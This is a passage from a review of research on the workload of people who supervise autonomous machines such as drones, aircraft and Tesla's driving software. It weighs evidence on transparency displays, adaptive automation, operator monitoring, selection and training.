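This would explain most of the evidence. The Autopilot drives correspond to the 95% of the time when little happens. The meta-analysis found that workload was lower and performance better under those conditions, but that performance was worse after failures. However, researchers mostly measured how well people performed after a failure, not how demanding the work was, so the peak of 90 is a guess. People may also perform badly because they were inattentive or out of practice when the failure began,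 even if the takeover is no harder than manual work.

The example so far involves only traditional automation. Suppose an autonomous machine also does something puzzling 15% of the time, such as leaving its route, and working out why has a load of 60. If failures still take up 5% of the time, the average load is 0.80 × 20 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 90 = 29.5. Autonomy would demand more than traditional automation, as Matthews and colleagues suggest, but much less on average than manual work. An experiment that compared the autonomous machine only with manual work would show a large reduction in load but not the increase over traditional automation.

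An autonomous machine might also prevent some failures or handle them itself. If it prevented every failure without causing more puzzles, the average would be 26 and the peak only 60. The net effect therefore depends on how often each kind of event occurs and how demanding it is. Experiments on the degree of automation provide little information about the puzzles.

### Why more automation is not the same as autonomy

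The more automated software in Griffiths's experiment did every stage of the work, from detecting a conflict to resolving it, but its solution was always to instruct one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. It was highly automated but had almost no autonomy. A planning program, by contrast, might weigh wind, fuel and possible sightings to devise a search pattern that nobody had thought of, then leave the operator to fly it. This program does less of the work, but its choice is much less predictable, and the operator has to assess it.

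A ranking by degree of automation measures how much a machine does, not how well its operator can predict what it will do. The two are related, since a machine can choose its own course of action only if it makes some of the decisions. But a machine can also make decisions by a fixed rule that its operator knows well, so a more automated machine is not necessarily harder to predict.

Researchers often say "autonomy" when they mean the degree of automation. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four "levels of autonomy" taken from an older scale of automation. Forty-one people supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers and other possible targets, and the software gave different amounts of help in identifying what the drones had photographed.

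| What the software did with each target it found | Workload (TLX) | Targets correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Left the person to label it | 61.2 | 84.3% |
| Suggested a label | 60.8 | 85.0% |
| Selected a label and waited for approval | 54.0 | 89.1% |
| Labelled it, and the person could change the label | 52.6 | 88.5% |

Workload fell as the software did more, but people corrected fewer of its labelling mistakes when it no longer waited for approval. This resembles the trade-off in the meta-analysis. The result is limited evidence about autonomy because the software was doing more of the same job, not choosing between courses of action. Each mission also lasted only five minutes, too short to show much about boredom or fatigue.

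In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, 28 people rated their workload while working with assistive robots. They reported lower workload under full automation than under manual or shared control. Shared control did not significantly reduce workload compared with manual control.

Automation that changes how much it does is slightly closer to autonomy, because the operator has to keep up with the changes. Taylor (2012) tested this with a simulated uncrewed vehicle in *Comparing Types Of Adaptive Automation Within A Multi-tasking Environment*. When the driving automation adjusted to the demands of the task, workload rose and performance fell. When a beep that helped people notice things was adjusted in the same way, both workload and performance fell. Automation that adjusts is therefore not always more taxing, and Taylor's vehicle still did not choose its own goals or routes.

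### The few direct comparisons

Very few experiments compare an autonomous system with traditional automation while keeping everything else the same. The experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, those by Griffiths and Rebensky, and most of the comparisons in O'Neill's review varied how much the machine did, so none of them isolates the effect of a machine choosing for itself.

Results from simple automation may not carry over to more agent-like systems. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that displays showing what the automation was doing helped people when it controlled individual components, but they could not repeat this result with automation that carried out procedures. However, a program that follows a written procedure may make few choices of its own, so it may not be very agent-like. The experiments also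 tested displays and did not compare how demanding the two kinds of system were.

Nordhoff and colleagues' 2022 interviews with 103 Tesla users come closest to a direct comparison, since 82% of the users had both standard Autopilot and FSD Beta. Autopilot was mainly for highways, while FSD Beta also drove on city streets, where it changed lanes, made turns and steered around other vehicles. Both systems were SAE level 2.

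Drivers reported less workload and stress with Autopilot but more with FSD Beta, because they had to be ready for FSD Beta to do something unsafe at any moment. The argument about autonomy predicts this difference, which occurred even though both systems have the same official level of automation.

However, the interviews do not compare Autopilot and FSD Beta fairly. City streets are more demanding than highways whoever is driving, and FSD Beta was unfinished software that made more mistakes. Participants had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for only eight. The researchers recruited them through online Tesla communities, and Tesla had chosen who could use FSD Beta, partly by how safely they drove. Any of these differences could explain some of the extra stress.

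Autonomous systems also change faster than researchers can study them. In the 2026 test that Cannon describes, the evaluators warned that Tesla's software now drove so smoothly in fair conditions that drivers lowered their guard and failed to intervene when it made a sudden mistake. The drivers Nordhoff interviewed in 2022 had found the software stressful because they constantly expected mistakes. If both accounts are typical, better software has made supervision less stressful on average, but drivers now have to stay ready for rarer mistakes.

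## How far design, training and selection lower the demands

If a better display or better training removes a demand, the demand came from the system's design, not from autonomy itself. The crew of flight 214, for instance, would have had one less hazard to watch for if the autothrottle had sounded a warning when it stopped controlling the speed.

A display can make a demand easier to meet without removing its cause. Suppose the third search aircraft turns inland and sends the message "Possible wreckage at river mouth, back on route in four minutes". Suppose it sends such a message on 95% of deliberate detours and on 5% of turns caused by a sensor fault or a mode error, and that an attacker would fake one half the time. Given the earlier probabilities, the message raises the chance of a deliberate detour from 42% to 80%, and leaves a fault and a mode error at about 2% each. The operator's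 uncertainty falls from 1.89 bits to 0.91. For a traditional aircraft that sends no messages, it is 1.57 bits, so a well-designed autonomous machine can be easier to interpret than a badly designed conventional one. But the chance of an attack is still 16%, and the operator doesn't yet know whether the detour is a good idea.

Unlike design, training and selection leave the task's demands unchanged. They lower workload because the person doing the task is better able to meet those demands.

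### Showing what the machine is doing, and why

Transparency is how far a machine shows what it is doing, why, what it will do next and how sure it is. (Designers of remote-controlled robots sometimes use the word for almost the opposite, a machine so responsive that its user forgets it is there.) A widely used model, set out in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, divides this information into three levels:

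| Level | What the machine shows | Example from the third aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current actions and plans | "Leaving route for the river mouth" |
| 2 | Its reasoning | "Camera detected an orange object, and the current could have carried wreckage there" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, usually with how sure it is | "Back on route in four minutes, 70% sure the object is debris" |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended its best and second-best plans. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. As the display showed more, people performed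 better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload or response time.

A plausible reason can also make a bad plan more persuasive. But in one of the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, people with a more transparent agent accepted more of its correct proposals and rejected more of its incorrect ones. That is much better evidence of good judgement than a rise in compliance alone.

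The rise in trust is not clearly a benefit. Mercado's agent made the same proportion of mistakes at every level of transparency, so people came to trust it more although it was no more reliable. They may have trusted it too little at first, or the fuller display may have made it look more competent. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments in which trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included the agent's uncertainty. This seems reasonable, since learning that an agent is uncertain is no reason to rely on it more.

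Transparency can also reduce the diagnosis an operator must do to know which part of a job to take over. The review describes experiments with uncrewed aircraft in which people understood the situation better and reported a lower workload when the aircraft gave information about what it could still do. One message was a request for the operator to control the altitude and speed, with a note that the aircraft could still follow its flight path.

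Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without experience of the job, and some samples were as small as ten. Most of the agents either proposed plans for a person to approve or carried out a task that the person only had to watch. The results are therefore a weaker guide to supervising an aircraft that has already changed course on its own.

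### A wingman that states its intention to help

Most transparent displays explain a machine's calculations, but Panganiban and colleagues (2020) tested a more social kind of message. According to the review, participants flew with an automated wingman that dealt with enemy missile sites, and they reported a lower workload when the wingman communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors.

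This is some of the clearest evidence that design can ease the social demands of supervision, because the message changed what people believed about their partner's role. It is less clear whether the relief was justified. Participants only monitored the wingman, so the experiment could not test whether those who felt supported would have been slower to step in when support failed to arrive. A company could also add such a message to an unreliable machine.

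### When more information adds load

Extra information can lower workload by saving people from guessing, or raise it by giving them more to process, as *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* points out. Workload rose with transparency in only two experiments in the 17-study review. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols. In the other, the rise came mainly from the TLX physical demand scale, and the researchers suggested that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

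Information can also be useless without doing harm. One robot in the review explained that it was turning because it had detected an obstacle. Adding that the turn was to avoid a collision did not improve people's awareness, presumably because they had already inferred this.

The value of an explanation depends on how often it replaces an investigation. If a message about a detour takes 10 seconds to read, and working out the reason without it takes a minute, the messages save time only if the operator would otherwise have investigated more than one detour in six. An operator who would have investigated one in twenty would spend 200 seconds reading for every minute saved, so a display that gives reasons only on request would be better. Midwood suggests that a pilot in combat may get more from a recommendation, its rationale, the machine's confidence and its next action than from an exhaustive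 explanation.

### Help that switches on and off

Adaptive automation adjusts how much of the work a machine does based on the task or the operator's measured state. In principle, it takes over work when the operator is overloaded and hands it back when they have too little to do. This would address both overload and passive fatigue, which is difficult with a fixed division of work.

The type of help matters as well as the timing. In Taylor's experiment with a simulated uncrewed vehicle, 60 students had to drive a route, look for threats on video and watch a map for changes. About half heard a beep whenever the map changed, and software drove for the rest. Those who heard the beep identified 55% of the changes, against 42% for those with the driving aid. The students were short of visual attention, and driving was the easy part of the job.

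Students with the more useful aid, the beep, also felt they worked harder. They rated their time pressure at 65 out of 100 and their effort at 74, compared with 51 and 62 for the other group. The beep may have made them notice how much they were missing and try harder.

Each aid came in a version that stayed on and a version that switched on and off as the task became harder or easier. Switching lowered the share of map changes that students identified from 43% to 41% with the driving aid and from 60% to 50% with the beep. Judging by the students' heartbeats, switching raised workload with the driving aid and lowered it with the beep, but the questionnaire showed neither effect. Students were slightly better at detecting threats on the video with the switching version of each aid.

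The experiment is good evidence about which aid to provide but poor evidence about adapting it, because the adaptive aid was badly timed. The aid followed each change in difficulty after a three-minute delay, to imitate the time software would need to detect the change, and the difficulty usually changed every six minutes. It was therefore on for half of the difficult time and half of the easy time. Students with the adaptive aid had half as much help as a constant aid would have given them, timed no better than chance, and those with the driving aid had to drive by hand for half the session. That alone could explain the rise in workload, so the experiment does not establish that adaptive help backfires when it supports the wrong part of the task.

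### Asking pilots before taking over

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested adaptive automation on 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate was too high, the software either suggested automating a task or took it over without asking, and it did the reverse when the estimate was too low. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a change.

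The table gives some of the averages, with the minus signs removed from the performance scores. Higher is better in every row except workload.

| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
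| Radios | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and harmed multitasking, monitoring and prediction, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding flying. But their own averages show better multitasking, monitoring and prediction with the panel. Only understanding was better without it, and the aviators' workload ratings did not differ significantly. Either the table or the analysis appears to reverse the direction of the scores. Until the researchers resolve this, the study should not count as evidence that transparency adds load. The panel also let aviators adjust how the software made its decisions, so it gave them more control as well as more information.

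The case is stronger for having the system ask before it changes which jobs are automated. Aviators did much better on the radios and understood the situation better when they could accept or refuse each change. Some of the gain in understanding may come from the test itself, since one question was about which jobs had recently been automated, and people who decide on each change are more likely to remember it.

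Vogl and colleagues also report that asking aviators before automating a task improved trust. Aviators spent less time looking at the automated fuel task when they had agreed to hand it over, but their stated trust did not differ significantly. The software scored only about 80% of the maximum on that task, so looking at it less could equally indicate overtrust. Because every session used adaptive automation, the study can't show whether it helped.

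### Monitoring the operator

The Army's software used a model of the task because the researchers considered it not yet technically feasible to turn noisy signals from the body into useful actions. Better sensors would not fully solve this problem, because a model that performs well on old data may fail on new pilots or in new conditions, as Midwood notes.

False alarms would be common even with a fairly good detector. Suppose a pilot is overloaded for 50 minutes in every 1,000, and the software detects 40 of them but also raises an alarm in a tenth of the other minutes. Then 95 of its 135 alarms, about 70%, would come when the pilot is coping. Midwood recommends matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak signs of overload might lead only to closer monitoring and moderate signs to a simpler display, while a transfer of control would need both strong evidence and a serious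 danger. The proposal is sensible, but Midwood presents it as something for researchers to test.

Workload should be moderate rather than as low as possible. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes performance as best at moderate levels, with more errors when people have too little or too much to do. A monitor that detected passive fatigue could therefore give the operator another task. The simulator drivers' faster reactions after answering text messages in an automated car suggest that this might work, although the timing of the messages was not based on measured fatigue.

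Monitoring pilots may relieve one kind of demand but add a social one. Midwood warns that if a system abruptly takes over because it estimates that the pilot is overloaded, it could threaten the pilot's professional identity and make the pilot less willing to rely on it later. Military pilots sometimes avoid health care for fear of losing their flying status. They may be just as wary of a sensor that records their lapses, unless their employer keeps the data out of career decisions.

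### Choosing operators

Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, combined earlier research for the US Air Force to find out who performs well with automation. Spatial ability had the strongest correlation with performance (0.52). Four other traits have figures for work with automation and for separate tests of monitoring and multitasking:

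| Trait | Work with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Self-rated control of attention | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

A correlation of 0.43 is useful for selection but far from decisive. If an air force took the half of its applicants with the best working memory, their average performance would be at about the 63rd percentile of all applicants. If it chose the most conscientious half instead, the average would be at only about the 58th.

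Conscientiousness could be a drawback in a busy job. Brady and colleagues suggest that conscientious people may insist on doing work that they should leave to the machine. In Lin's drone simulation, conscientious students relied less on the software under high workload, were less accurate and missed more tasks.

The personality results are uncertain because most of the experiments were small and many used very short questionnaires, which tend to hide real relationships. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness in work with automation runs from 0.08 to 0.42, and the one for extraversion from −0.44 to 0.36. The result for boredom proneness looks wrong. People prone to boredom reportedly performed better with automation (0.31), yet Brady and colleagues explain the link by saying that such people have trouble sustaining attention, which should make them perform worse.

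For self-regulation, coping style may be the most useful trait to test. People who deal with stress by concentrating on the task did better at monitoring (0.34), and those who try to avoid thinking about the problem did worse (−0.33). But an operator who is resilient to one kind of stress may not be resilient to others. Matthews, Lin and Wohleber (2017) argue in *Personality, Stress and Resilience* that different traits matter for different stressors and outcomes. This fits the drone experiment in which persistent students coped better with overload but not clearly with criticism.

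Brady and colleagues found too few studies of teamwork with machines to include it in their calculations, so there is little evidence on how to select people for the social demands. Selectors could test for the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is broken. In one study they cite, people who held this belief trusted automation more at first and lost trust faster when it made errors. Such people might work well with an autopilot that seldom fails but struggle with an aircraft that usually makes good choices and occasionally makes poor ones.

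Reasoning ability predicts performance in most complex jobs, and the predictions above come from work with automation in general, so this evidence does not show that working with autonomous systems takes a special kind of person.

### Training for faults and for teamwork

Training is most likely to help when operators can learn a check that works. Zhu's participants, who compared the camera feed with the map, recognised most attacks on their drones after very little training. The study had no untrained group, so the effect of the training is unknown, but the result suggests that the skill does not take years to learn.

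Diagnosing faults is harder to practise on an autonomous machine than on traditional automation. An instructor can work through an autopilot's known failures one by one, but nobody can list every bad choice an aircraft might make when it plans its own detours. Operators are therefore better off practising a method, such as checking the aircraft's position and then its reasons for the detour. They also need a response that is safe whichever of several explanations is correct, like the one that saved the Lion Air crew on the evening before the crash.

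Simulators can mislead people about how often things go wrong. If half the detours in training are unsound, trainees get plenty of practice but may learn to expect trouble. They would then call back many healthy aircraft in service, where perhaps one detour in 100 is unsound. Instructors could teach recognition by showing trainees many bad detours, then run long sessions in which almost every detour is sound. These sessions would also let operators practice staying attentive, which they cannot do during constant emergencies.

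People who play more video games do better with automation (0.30 in Brady's analysis), but a 2018 meta-analysis that Brady and colleagues cite found no evidence that game training improves cognitive ability. Gaming experience may therefore be more useful for selecting operators than for training them.

For teamwork training, Midwood proposes practice with false alarms, missed detections, lost communications and conflicting recommendations. Some of the burden may be easier to remove by design. For instance, if a software teammate doesn't volunteer information, trainers can teach people to ask for it more often, or engineers can make the software report it unprompted. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argues that information should flow both ways between teammates, so the machine also needs information about what the person is doing.

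### Which demands the remedies reach

The evidence is strongest for cognitive demands and weakest for self-regulation, where several remedies are plausible but rest on indirect support.

| Remedy | Cognitive demands | Social demands | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Better decisions about a machine's proposals, with mixed effects on awareness | Lower workload with a wingman that stated its support | No direct support |
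| Adaptive automation | Depends on the type of aid, with no clear benefit from adapting it | Less checking when pilots consent, which may be overtrust | Could relieve passive fatigue |
| Operator monitoring | Too many false alarms likely | May make the operator feel judged | Could detect fatigue early |
| Selection | Finds people who perform better | Little to go on | Coping style predicts monitoring |
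| Training | Promising for specific checks | Proposals only | Long, quiet simulations might help |

These results don't show how much of the burden comes from autonomy, because the transparency experiments compared different displays rather than autonomous and traditional machines. Suppose an autonomous aircraft has a workload score of 50 with a poor display and a traditional one has 35. If a good display brings both down to 30, the extra 15 points came from the poor display. If it lowers each score by 10, the 15-point gap remains and must have another cause.
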